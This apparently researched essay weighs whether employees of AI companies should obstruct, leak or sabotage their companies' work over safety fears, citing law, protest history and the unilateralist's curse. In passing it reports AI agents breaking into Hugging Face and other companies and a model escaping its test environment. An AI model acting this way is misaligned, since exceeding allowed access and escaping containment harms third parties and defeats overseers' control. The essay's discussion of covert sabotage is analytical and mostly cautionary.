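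Most historians now doubt that Heisenberg deliberately obstructed the German nuclear program, but decades of research and secret recordings of him haven't settled the dispute. Difficult projects usually fail even when nobody obstructs them, so failure is poor evidence of obstruction. Suppose that one in 20 scientists on such projects secretly obstructs them, and that projects fail 90% of the time with an obstructing scientist and 70% of the time without one. Learning that a project failed then raises the probability that a given scientist obstructed it from 5% to only about 6%.

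A scientist's own claim to have obstructed a project is weak evidence, because after a defeat those who tried to do the work and failed have as much reason to claim scruples as those who had them. She could have written down her intentions at the time, but keeping that record would have been dangerous. By contrast, nobody disputes that Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. An AI engineer who obstructs in secret therefore gives up the public signal that made some resignations worthwhile, and if she later tells the truth, people will have little reason to believe her.

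### What the law says

Poor work is not a crime, and in the United States the usual penalty is dismissal, which may also cost an AI employee her unvested shares. Doing poor work on purpose is riskier. California's labour code requires paid employees to use ordinary care and diligence, and makes them liable for damage they cause by culpable negligence. American courts also recognise a duty of loyalty to an employer, and in New York they can order a persistently disloyal employee to return pay she received while disloyal. Federal labour law usually does not protect employees who slow down together, just as it usually does not protect those who hold a partial strike.

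English law treats even work-to-rule as a breach of contract in some circumstances. In 1972 railway workers disrupted the trains by following the rule book to the letter, and the Court of Appeal held that they had broken their contracts. Lord Denning said that a worker need not do more than his contract requires and may withdraw his goodwill, but may not wilfully obstruct his employer's business. The law therefore distinguishes an engineer who goes home on time to see her children from one who does so to stop a training run. The second engineer is protected against dismissal if a union has held a valid ballot for action short of a strike, but not if she acts alone and in secret.

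**Damage to systems or data.** Employees who damage their employer's systems or data may be committing a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and counts impairing data or programs as damage. In 2025 a jury convicted Davis Lu, a software developer at the power management company Eaton, of planting malicious code in its systems after a reorganisation reduced his responsibilities. Investigators traced the code to his user ID. He faced up to ten years in prison, according to ITPro's *‘Insiders don’t need to break in’*, and a judge later sentenced him to four. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also sets a maximum of ten years for most unauthorised acts intended to impair a computer.

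An employee might answer that the company had given her access to the system. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the American law, ruling in *Van Buren v. United States* that someone who is entitled to see information doesn't commit computer fraud merely by looking at it for an improper purpose. But that case was about access, not damage. In 2017 a federal appeals court had upheld the conviction of an IT worker who damaged his employer's systems before quitting, rejecting his argument that he was authorized to do so because his job included deleting files. It is less clear how a court would treat an engineer who deliberately wrote bad code as part of her assigned work, since prosecutors would have to prove that she meant it to cause damage.

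Good motives are unlikely to be a legal defense for an employee who breaks the law to obstruct work she thinks dangerous. Courts sometimes excuse people who break the law to prevent a greater harm, but generally only if the harm was imminent and they had no reasonable lawful alternative. An AI employee can resign, speak in public or write to California's attorney general, and a catastrophe she expects within a few years is not imminent in the usual legal sense.

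An employer can also sue an employee who obstructs its work. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sought $1.1 million from an intern it accused of sabotaging its AI training, according to A&O Shearman's *Increasing Insider Threats And The Importance Of AI Governance* (2024).

### Has anyone done it?

As of late November 2026, nobody has publicly documented an employee sabotaging an AI company's work for the sake of safety. The clearest known case of an insider damaging AI training involved a ByteDance intern, and there is no sign that he was worried about safety. ByteDance said he had "maliciously interfered" with a research project in 2024, that its commercial products were unaffected and that it had fired him. According to Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, an anonymous commenter claimed the sabotage had ruined several months of a team's research.

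Poison Fountain, a campaign begun in January 2026 to spoil the data that AI companies collect from the web, comes closer in its motives. Futurism reports that a source told The Register, another technology news site, that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. If that is true, they are employees acting against their own industry, but from outside the companies' systems, as anyone else could.

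The lack of cases is weak evidence that obstruction is rare. A company that discovered sabotage might dismiss the employee quietly rather than tell its investors, and withheld effort leaves almost no evidence. Some employees may already be obstructing their companies' work and causing delays that outsiders attribute to caution. It is equally possible that the few people who consider obstruction mostly decide against it, like the commenter who thought about taking a job at OpenAI.

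## Does employee resistance change what companies do?

An engineer who obstructs in secret will probably never learn whether she changed anything. Open resistance leaves a public record, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. Those who urge AI employees to organise cite Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. Sceptics point out that in April 2026 Google signed a classified Pentagon contract on the day that hundreds of employees asked it to refuse. An employee who thinks open protest is useless has less reason to risk her career on it, and may find secret acts more tempting.

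The table lists the main episodes. The outcomes for the Google walkout, Amazon and GitHub come from *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022).

| Episode | What employees wanted | What the company did | How soon | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the drone contract and a ban on warfare technology | Let the contract lapse and pledged not to build weapons | Two months | No: Palantir took over the work and Google dropped the pledge in 2025 |
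| Google, Project Dragonfly, 2018 | An end to work on a censored search engine for China | Ended it | Within a year | Apparently |
| Google walkout, 2018 | Better handling of sexual harassment | Stopped forcing staff to take disputes to private arbitration | Three months | Yes, and a 2022 federal law now lets US employees take harassment claims to court |
| Amazon, facial recognition, 2018 | An end to sales to police | Suspended police use for a year | Two years | Amazon extended the ban indefinitely in 2021 |
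| GitHub, 2019 | An end to its contract with US immigration enforcement | Kept the contract | No concession | – |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Sam Altman's return and a new board | Reinstated him, and most of the directors who had removed him left | Two days | Yes |
| OpenAI exit agreements, 2024 | Freedom for former staff to criticise the company | Released most of them from the ban | Days after the press reported it | Apparently |
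| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | An end to the Israeli cloud contract | Dismissed protesters and kept the contract | No concession | – |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | Refusal of the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI signed a deal, then added wording against domestic surveillance to the contract | It signed within hours | No common front: Google signed in April |
| Google, April 2026 | Refusal of classified work | Signed the contract | No concession | – |
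| DeepMind union, 2026 | Recognition | Refused, but offered talks | Within weeks | Ballot still to come in December |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for developing ways to slow AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request and later paused some training | Days, then weeks | OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August |
| DeepMind contracts, October 2026 | An end to the lifelong ban on criticising the company | Prepared to amend them | Within weeks | Not yet settled |

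Employees did best when their requests concerned their own treatment. The latest example came after Sofia Liguori published her DeepMind contract, which barred her from ever criticising the company. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind now wants to change that clause, even in existing contracts. Such a clause is worth little to a company and embarrassing to defend in public. But removing it can matter a great deal later, because it lets people with more serious warnings speak.

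Of the five attempts to keep a company out of military or immigration contracts, only the Maven protest succeeded, and that contract was worth about $9 million. Boag and colleagues explain such differences with a rule from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." The OpenAI letter of 2023 seems to fit this rule even though employees won a large demand within two days, because the directors gave up the most and OpenAI's largest investor supported the employees.

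### What researchers have found

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, tried to explain the early successes. He reviewed campaigns from 2013 to 2019 against autonomous weapons, for AI ethics and safety, and inside technology companies. He then checked AI workers' situation against five conditions that help employees to bargain. Four were in their favour:

- their employers depended on the goodwill of consumers;
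- their employers could not run with a skeleton staff;
- demand for their skills exceeded supply;
- many of them were willing to act together or leave.

On the last point, a small British survey suggested that 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers in general. The fifth condition, the structure of bargaining, favoured employers because few staff belonged to unions and many had signed confidentiality agreements.

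Belfield chose his cases to illustrate the activism, and most of them had at least partly succeeded. The same conditions may have held in campaigns that failed, so his method can't show which conditions mattered. Boag and colleagues likewise object that a handful of prominent examples doesn't explain why some campaigns win and others lose. Belfield wrote, cautiously, that activism had "temporarily paused, and perhaps lastingly complicated" relations between the US military and technology companies. Google has since returned to classified work, which suggests that the effect was temporary.

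Boag and colleagues used a larger collection, the Collective Action in Tech archive, and sorted 150 protests over ethical issues by type. Almost half (73) were letters or petitions, and 11 were protest strikes. They found no strike by a majority of a company's staff. They write that campaigns by 1–3% of a workforce sometimes won in 2017 and 2018. The early letters worked partly because companies feared losing recruits. Companies then learned that they can put up with some bad press and wait if employees only write letters. Companies can wait partly because engineers who stop work, unlike delivery drivers, do no immediate damage.

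Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, also thinks victories have become rarer, because companies retaliate more and now sign contracts that customers can enforce even if staff object. He and a colleague searched 11,859 newspaper articles and found 153 actions by employees of Google and Microsoft, which peaked in the late 2010s. But Abdalla counted actions and motives, not results, so his claim that victories are rarer depends on comparing well-known cases. He also acknowledges that the decline after 2020 may reflect less newspaper coverage rather than fewer protests.

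Abdalla then asked current and recent employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in protests, to compare tactics. They rated quitting in protest as much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. They rated deliberately slow or obstructive work among the least effective tactics. Only five people completed the whole comparison, and they were giving their impressions, but their low rating of obstruction is notable because they were experienced activists.

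Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, who created the archive, studied its AI-related actions in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2024). They found 25 between 2010 and 2020, of which 19 included an open letter and ten opposed a particular contract. The paper examines how workers justify their claim to a say over AI, and does not calculate how often they got their way. So none of this research provides a success rate.

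### Why famous cases overstate success

A simple count of outcomes would also be misleading, because researchers find their cases in newspapers, which are more likely to report a campaign when a large company backs down. If employees ran 100 campaigns and won ten, for example, newspapers might report nine of the victories but only 18 of the 90 defeats. Researchers would then find 27 campaigns with nine victories and conclude that employees win a third of the time instead of a tenth.

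Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched only in English, and 58% of the actions in their full archive took place at seven American companies. Such archives also leave out some successes, such as when managers drop a plan because they expect a protest and no journalist hears of it. Nobody knows how common this is, so the true success rate could be higher than the recorded cases suggest.

Researchers also reuse the same cases. Belfield, Boag and colleagues, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, and Abdalla all discuss Google's withdrawal from Maven, and *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, published in 2025, cites Belfield. Readers may therefore mistake several accounts of Maven for separate successes.

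A study's date also affects which protests it counts as successes. In 2022, Boag and colleagues could reasonably include Maven, because Google had not yet withdrawn its pledge. They warned that companies might later go back on concessions, and that an archive of separate protests would not show such reversals.

Employees may also get credit for things that would have happened without them. In December 2016, tech workers began signing a pledge not to help build the register of Muslims in the United States that Donald Trump had suggested during his campaign. In all, 2,843 people signed, several large companies made similar promises, and the administration did not pursue the plan. Boag and colleagues count this as a success. But the companies gave up no existing business by promising, and nobody can tell whether the administration would otherwise have built the register.

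Other victories had several causes. In June 2020, 250 Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel its contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan recount that Microsoft ignored the request but banned the use of its facial recognition software the following month. Millions of people were protesting against police violence at the time, and IBM and Amazon also restricted their facial recognition products. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a paper that gives employees and the media joint credit even for the Maven victory, since employees leaked news of the project, journalists reported it, and employees then signed their letter.

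### What caused the September 2026 commitments?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Astral Codex Ten describes the promised evaluators as independent people with the same access as employees.

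Employees could claim some credit, since Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days earlier and more than 1,000 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July. But OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face that month, and each of these events explains a different part of what the companies did.

The break-in best explains why the companies promised *evaluators*. OpenAI could hardly expect people to trust its own account of its agents after they had attacked another company, and METR had already investigated the incident from outside. Anthropic's models had also broken into real companies. The two-month gap between the break-in and the commitments weakens this explanation, but investigators needed some of that time, and OpenAI, METR and others published their findings only in late August.

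Amodei probably took the language of his title from *Pacing the Frontier*, which also showed him that many of his staff would support him. But the signatories had asked for government support and did not mention embedded evaluators. Amodei had signed the statement himself, and when Anthropic endorsed it, the company said its own research, published in June, pointed to the same need (Mowshowitz reproduces the endorsement). Anthropic's leaders had apparently begun to favour pacing before their employees publicly asked for it.

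Coxon's resignation best explains the date. Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, as Nolan notes, but this time Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks added their public support. If the resignation had an effect, they may have contributed as much to that effect as Coxon did. But four days is a short time to choose a new policy and write an essay about it, so Amodei may already have been working on both.

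Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported on 9 September that Anthropic hoped to list as early as mid-October. A promise of outside scrutiny might reassure investors worried about rogue models. OpenAI had a further reason to match Anthropic's promise, because Altman would have looked careless if he had refused.

Internal records could settle much of this. If Anthropic was negotiating with evaluators before 8 September, Coxon did not cause the commitment, though he may have hurried it along. If it was negotiating before 28 July, the letter did not cause it either. Interviews with the executives would help less, because they would probably rather say they acted on principle than that their staff or investors forced them. Another test would be to look at companies that experienced only one of the events. The letter would look more important if a company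 had independently promised the same access after its staff signed the letter, even though its models had not broken into anything.

Without that evidence, the most likely explanation is that the break-ins made some promise of outside scrutiny hard to avoid, and that employees affected the promise's timing and wording. They would still have had real influence, but much less than the order of events suggests.

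Employees may have more effect on whether the companies keep the promise. In October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside evaluators. Astral Codex Ten argues that companies struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them, and suggests that organised staff could demand that the evaluators be in place by a fixed date. An executive who wants to keep the promise might welcome this, since it would make the promise more credible to rivals.

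### Is leverage shrinking?

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, advised AI researchers who disliked a company's work to "vote with their feet". He said that researchers were scarce, which gave each of them a lot of power. Belfield, who quotes him, expected universities to train many more researchers and wondered whether demand would keep up, but did not consider that AI might do some of their work.

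Anthropic says its AI already does some of its employees' work. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, compared with less than 1% in February. The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

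These figures come from companies that want investors to think their models are powerful. The share of code is also a poor measure of how replaceable people are, because engineers still decide what to build and check the results. The research figure is more relevant, but Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led, and people supervised that work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. Even so, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, and employees who count on being irreplaceable in two years are taking a risk.

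As AI does more of the work, engineers who mainly write code are likely to lose leverage first. Senior researchers who choose the experiments could gain some for a time, since each directs more work. But AI also makes it easier for colleagues to cover for them if they stop work. Suppose ten researchers direct a project and two go on strike. The other eight each have to take on a quarter more work, which is much easier if agents do the routine part. More of the ten would have to strike to delay the project.

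A smaller group of senior people would therefore have the leverage, and many of them may not be protected by American labour law. The DeepMind staff in London still seem hard to replace. The employees Steinhorn interviewed said the technology changes so quickly that new recruits might be out of date by the time they had learned the job. These employees support the union and have reason to emphasise its strength, but the same rapid change could soon weaken their bargaining position.

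### Acting now or waiting

Some organisers conclude that employees should act soon. Astral Codex Ten warns that employees may never have this much leverage again, and DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before the company can claim that automation has made researchers replaceable. If they are right, an employee who waits for conclusive evidence of danger may get it only after the company no longer needs her cooperation.

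The reply is that people who act in a hurry are more often mistaken. Suppose an employee who calls for a strike today has a 50% chance of being right about the danger, while one who waits three months for more evidence has an 80% chance. Suppose also that a mistaken strike does as much harm as a justified one does good. A strike today then achieves nothing on average. If employees lose half their leverage while they wait, a strike in three months still achieves on average 30% of the good that a justified strike would do today (0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2)). Waiting is worse only if their leverage almost disappears or the disaster happens first.

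In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to the board before they could have known whether it had good reason to dismiss Altman, which shows how a deadline affects judgement.

Employees have a much stronger reason to organise quickly than to strike quickly. If they form a group now and never need it, they lose little, but a group is hard to build during a crisis. McAlevey advises organisers to test their support with small joint actions before risking a public confrontation. Boag and colleagues give the example of a union at Google's parent company whose members could all use the same background in video calls. If a group can't get its members to do even that, it would be foolish to call a strike. An early failure would also teach managers that they can ignore the next threat. Employees who fear that time is short could use that time to agree what evidence would justify stopping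 work, and to find out how many colleagues would join them.

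## How far can employees trust their own judgement of the danger?

Colleagues who try to agree on what would justify stopping work will probably disagree about how dangerous the work is, as specialists do. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. At most one of them can be close to right. An employee acting on her own estimate has to ask why it should be better than theirs.

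### What employees can see

An employee's main advantage is that she sees what happens inside the company. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that employees detect risks much better than regulators could, because AI changes quickly and few outsiders understand the technology or the companies' culture. It adds that in other industries whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits.

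These figures suggest that employees notice things auditors miss. They cover only real frauds, so they don't show how often employees raise the alarm over nothing. Fraud is also easier to judge than the danger of AI, because an investigator can check the accounts, whereas nobody can yet check a claim that AI will escape human control in 2029.

An employee deserves more trust when she reports something she saw, such as a skipped test or an agent that broke out of its test environment, than when she predicts what it will lead to. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, many AI employees concluded that the whole industry was moving too fast. Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts argue the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic.

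Some insiders' alarm carries extra weight because they had reasons to stay calm. Roy Bahat, who heads an investment firm, told The Irish Times that sober researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who once led its alignment research, to its non-profit board. That same week he warned of a "meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI "in the very near term", and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable (Ghaffary, 2026, *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*).

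### What distorts their judgement

But an employee sees only part of what her company knows, and her colleagues are not a random sample of people. The post *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* describes how a company could take risks that all its staff would rather avoid, without anyone planning it, for example by keeping unwelcome information within a few teams and hiring people who are unlikely to object. An OpenAI employee replied that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that people who care a lot often leave because of the stress. This employee thought most staff had no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. Another reader was troubled that so many people at different AI companies think their own would use its power better than whichever company replaced it, which can't be true of all of them.

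Surveys of worried people have the opposite fault. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* found that 59 people at a summit on existential security gave a median chance of 25% that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. One reader replied that sceptics seldom attend such summits. Another cited a forecasting tournament in which the middle 90% of estimates by experts and skilled forecasters put the chance that AI will cause extinction anywhere from under one in a million to 37%.

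An employee's shares give her a reason to think the danger is small, but people can also gain by warning about it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views. Critics often dismiss such warnings as marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. If he is right, some employees may have picked up the idea at work rather than drawn it from test results. That would help explain why so many of them believe it, but it wouldn't show that the idea is false.

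Many insiders don't believe the warnings. When the BBC asked people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about them, some answered "Lol". According to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, an Albanian report on the BBC's interviews, a former OpenAI colleague of Coxon's thought the fear was exaggerated because it came without details or evidence. This is a fair complaint, although nobody can give much detail about systems that don't exist yet.

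Estimates of the danger are also less precise than they look. Fortune cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when asked specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so the second figure should not have been higher. Axios notes that people inside a lab may say 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain.

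Someone in favour of drastic action can answer that the exact figure hardly matters, as Nate Soares did with his comparison to a bridge that might be unsafe. That is a strong argument for the company to slow down, but a weaker one for sabotage or a large leak, because an employee who has misjudged the danger may be equally wrong about what her act would do.

### The unilateralist's curse

Individual errors matter most when any one of many people can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air. Nineteen think the risks too great, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. All twenty want what is best for everyone, and their estimates may be accurate on average, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. At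 an AI company the most alarmed employee is in the position of the twentieth country, because a drastic act that one person can carry out alone will happen if she favours it.

If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of wrongly thinking the act is a good idea, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate of the act's value contains a random error. If the act's harm is about the size of a typical error, each person has a 16% chance of thinking the act beneficial, and with four people there is an even chance that somebody acts.

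Suppose an AI company has 500 employees, each with an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the danger calls for drastic action. The chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

The staff could agree that nobody will act unless at least 50 of them think it necessary. On average only five people make this judgement wrongly, so the chance of a wrongful act is close to zero. But the rule fails if the danger is real and hard to see. If each employee has only a 5% chance of recognising it, about 25 will, and the chance that at least 50 do is roughly four in a million, so the group will almost certainly not act.

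A rule requiring 15 people would do much better. Employees would act wrongly about once in 5,000 times and miss a real danger about once in 100. But they could choose 15 only if they already knew how often they make each kind of mistake.

An employee can also ask why nobody else has acted, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* recommends. Suppose that five people each judge correctly 75% of the time whether an act would do good, and that beforehand it was as likely to do good as harm. One of them thinks it would do good, and the other four do nothing. If they are silent because they think it harmful, the odds are 27 to 1 that she is wrong. But if all five reason like this, they will stay silent whatever they think, and she can learn nothing from their silence. At an AI company, her colleagues may also be silent because they are afraid to speak or have never seen the test result.

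Good intentions don't protect anyone from the curse. In 1939 Joseph Rotblat, who later left the Manhattan Project, realised that a uranium bomb might be possible and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind and told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The strongest evidence on the other side is historical. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in such situations should act alone less often, but they concede that this advice might have done harm in the past. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes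 better than the failures, and that people used to defer to authority too much, so the curse may have offset that error.

Employees of AI companies may still defer too much, which would help explain why none is known to have sabotaged a model for the sake of safety.

The curse also applies to companies. If any of several companies could release a dangerous model, the one most optimistic about its safety probably will. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that institutions usually catch such errors, as drug trials do when a researcher is too hopeful about a molecule. He expects them to work less well when disasters are rare, regulation is weak or the technology is new, and he thinks all three will be true of future AI. An engineer who doubts her own judgement because of the curse should also doubt her chief executive's.

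### When employees share their evidence

The calculations for 500 employees assumed that each judges independently. But The Irish Times reported that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind met to discuss the Hugging Face hack, and that many discussed Coxon's resignation in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Employees also often read the same documents, and similar pay gives them similar reasons to be calm.

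Suppose that when there is no real danger, there is a 5% chance that a misleading test result circulates and convinces a fifth of the staff that there is. Each employee still has a 1% chance of being wrong (0.05 × 0.2), but the mistakes now happen together, so there is a 95% chance that nobody is alarmed and a 5% chance that about 100 people are. Suppose also that when the danger is real, there is a 25% chance that a clear test result circulates and convinces a fifth of the staff, so each employee still has a 5% chance of recognising the danger. The table gives the chance that the drastic act happens.

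| Situation | One person is enough | 50 people must agree |
|---|---|---|
| No real danger, independent judgements | 99% | Almost 0% |
| No real danger, shared evidence | 5% | 5% |
| Real danger, independent judgements | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Real danger, shared evidence | 25% | 25% |

When everyone relies on the same evidence, the number of people who have to agree makes no difference. A lone employee is then much less likely to act wrongly than the curse suggests, but she is also less likely to catch a real danger, and a group of 50 is a much weaker safeguard. Real companies fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent evidence. Fifty people in different teams who separately reach the same conclusion provide strong evidence, but 50 people who read the same memo may know little more than one of them does.

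Bias from shared incentives is harder to correct, because it pushes everyone's judgement in the same direction. If owning valuable shares makes all the staff reluctant to see a danger, consulting more of them won't help.

### Which acts need the most certainty

| Act | People needed | What happens if the employee is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or resignation | One | The company reassigns the work or replaces her |
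| Collective letter | Many, to have much effect | The recipient can ignore it |
| Strike | Many | The strikers go back, though the lost time is gone |
| Confidential report to a regulator | One | The regulator can check it and drop it |
| Leaking documents | One | Nobody can make them secret again |
| Releasing a model's weights | One | Nobody can get them back |
| Secret slowness | One | The delay continues, because nobody knows its cause |
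| Sabotage | One | Colleagues may not find the damage |

Bostrom and colleagues say the unilateralist's curse is milder for acts that people can undo, although undoing them takes effort and the harm may come first. Employees therefore need the most certainty before releasing weights or sabotaging a model, because one person can do either and others may be unable to reverse it. Sabotage is also an example of what Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, where any one of the people a project depends on can ruin it. A mistaken strike call usually fails because too few colleagues join, unless they have all made the same mistake.

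One person can report a danger to a regulator, but the regulator still has to be convinced. Suppose employees judge the danger independently, and the regulator considers each report separately, acting on one in 50 mistaken reports and one in five sound ones. If there is no danger, the chance that it acts is about 10%, compared with the 99% chance that a lone employee does something drastic. If the danger is real, the regulator still acts about 99% of the time. In practice it would act on real dangers less often, because a regulator that had dismissed one report would probably dismiss others like it.

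### Checking a judgement before acting

An employee can start by asking her manager, who may know that another team has already run the test she thinks the company skipped. *Call on AI companies* cites figures from the US securities regulator's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise their concerns internally.

An employee who doesn't trust her managers can put a question anonymously to Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, leaving out confidential details. AIWI finds independent experts, passes on their answers and, if she is still worried, can refer her to an organisation with which she can share confidential information under legal privilege. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. It gives the example of Tom, an employee who has noticed that his company doesn't publish its safety tests and isn't sure whether he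 is overreacting. He asks only whether a lab should publish them.

*Launching Third Opinion* lists preventing false alarms as one aim of the service. The experts can tell Tom what other companies normally do, but they can't tell him whether he has misread a result they haven't seen. They may also share his assumptions, so he should ask for at least one expert who is sceptical about catastrophe.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could examine the results themselves. Anthropic has said it will use people from Faculty, an AI company that the consulting firm Accenture owns. According to Mesazhi, more than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking that such evaluators be meaningfully independent of the companies they assess.

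A whole profession can also pause work to compare views on its danger. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined genes from different organisms until they could discuss its safety. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing.

When such a meeting isn't possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining a vote among everyone able to take the action, and acting only if a majority would approve. They recognise that the choice of voters could skew the result. People who think AI too dangerous to build have often refused to join AI companies or have left them, so a vote among current staff would favour continuing to build it. An employee could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew what she knows, but she may be too ready to assume they would agree with her.

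As with resigning, she can write down in advance what she would have to see before taking any other step, and what would make her drop the idea. She might decide, for example, to write to the state attorney general if managers release a model that has escaped from its test environment, unless outside evaluators have confirmed that the fault is fixed. She should also write down predictions, such as how many serious incidents she expects in the next six months, and check them later. If she expected ten and there was one, she has reason to lower her other estimates.

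Written limits help only if they are specific. If an employee's note says she will act when things get much worse, she can always persuade herself that they have or haven't.

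## Where does legitimate resistance end?

An employee who writes down in advance what would make her act also needs to know which acts to rule out, however alarmed she becomes. People who argue about resistance at work rely on at least six different tests for this. They hold that an act is legitimate only if:

- it is lawful;
- it is open, and the person who does it accepts the consequences;
- it withdraws her own work and doesn't interfere with anyone else's;
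- it leaves the final decision with people whom others can hold to account;
- it is proportionate to the danger, and others can undo it;
- she has tried milder means first.

The choice of test makes little difference for most acts, but it matters a great deal for leaks and for strikes by people a company can't replace.

### What each test gets right and wrong

One great advantage of the law as a limit is that the employee doesn't set it herself. Elected legislators do, and they also represent people who worry less about AI than she does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers call it a kind of political "blackmail" when a minority breaks the law to impose its own view. But many of the rules that bind an AI employee were not made by legislators, such as the clause that barred Sofia Liguori from ever criticising DeepMind. People can also do damage while staying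 within the rules. *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes protesters who disrupt a legal system by following its rules in an exaggerated or literal way. An engineer on a release committee could pursue a saboteur's aim without breaking any rule by asking for every document she is entitled to see, one at a time, until the launch date has passed.

When someone acts openly, others can question her reasons and repair what she has done. If she also accepts dismissal or a fine, she shows that she is serious. But an engineer who deleted a year of research data and then waited for the police would meet both conditions despite the harm she had done. The conditions are also too strict for people who only provide information. The FBI official known as Deep Throat, who helped the Washington Post investigate the Watergate scandal, stayed anonymous for more than 30 years.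 Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, defends anonymity because whistleblowers risk their careers, long prison sentences and harm to their families. She adds that they can show sincerity in other ways, as Snowden did by accepting a choice between exile and prison.

The own-work test lets worried engineers stop their own work while their colleagues carry on, so neither group overrides the other's choice. But it sometimes forbids too much. If an engineer caught a colleague copying the model's weights for a foreign spy, the test would forbid her to disconnect his computer, because that would interfere with his work.

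The main objection to resistance is that an employee imposes her decision on everyone else, and the accountability test addresses this. The test lets her put a lot of pressure on managers, provided that the decision stays with someone whom shareholders, courts or voters can remove or punish. It works badly when the person escaping control is in authority. Suppose a chief executive secretly orders an engineer to train a model to obey him personally, even against the board. He is accountable on paper, but the people who could remove or punish him don't know about the order. The engineer should tell the directors. If he plans to use the model tonight and she can't reach them, it is unclear whether the test allows her to stop him.

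Since any employee may be wrong about the danger, we should ask how much harm her act would do if she were. Lai shows in *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience* that secret or unlawful acts can be preferable by this measure. Whistleblowing often does nothing worse to a government than embarrass it, whereas protesters who openly occupy an airport runway can disrupt flights around the world. Lai also thinks it matters who is harmed, because harm to the people responsible for a wrong is easier to justify than harm to bystanders. But a leak that does little harm can be proportionate even though nobody can make the document secret again, and some acts seem wrong even though they can be reversed. An engineer who locks her managers out of the release system and gives them the new password an hour later has done nothing they can't undo, but she ran part of the company for that hour.

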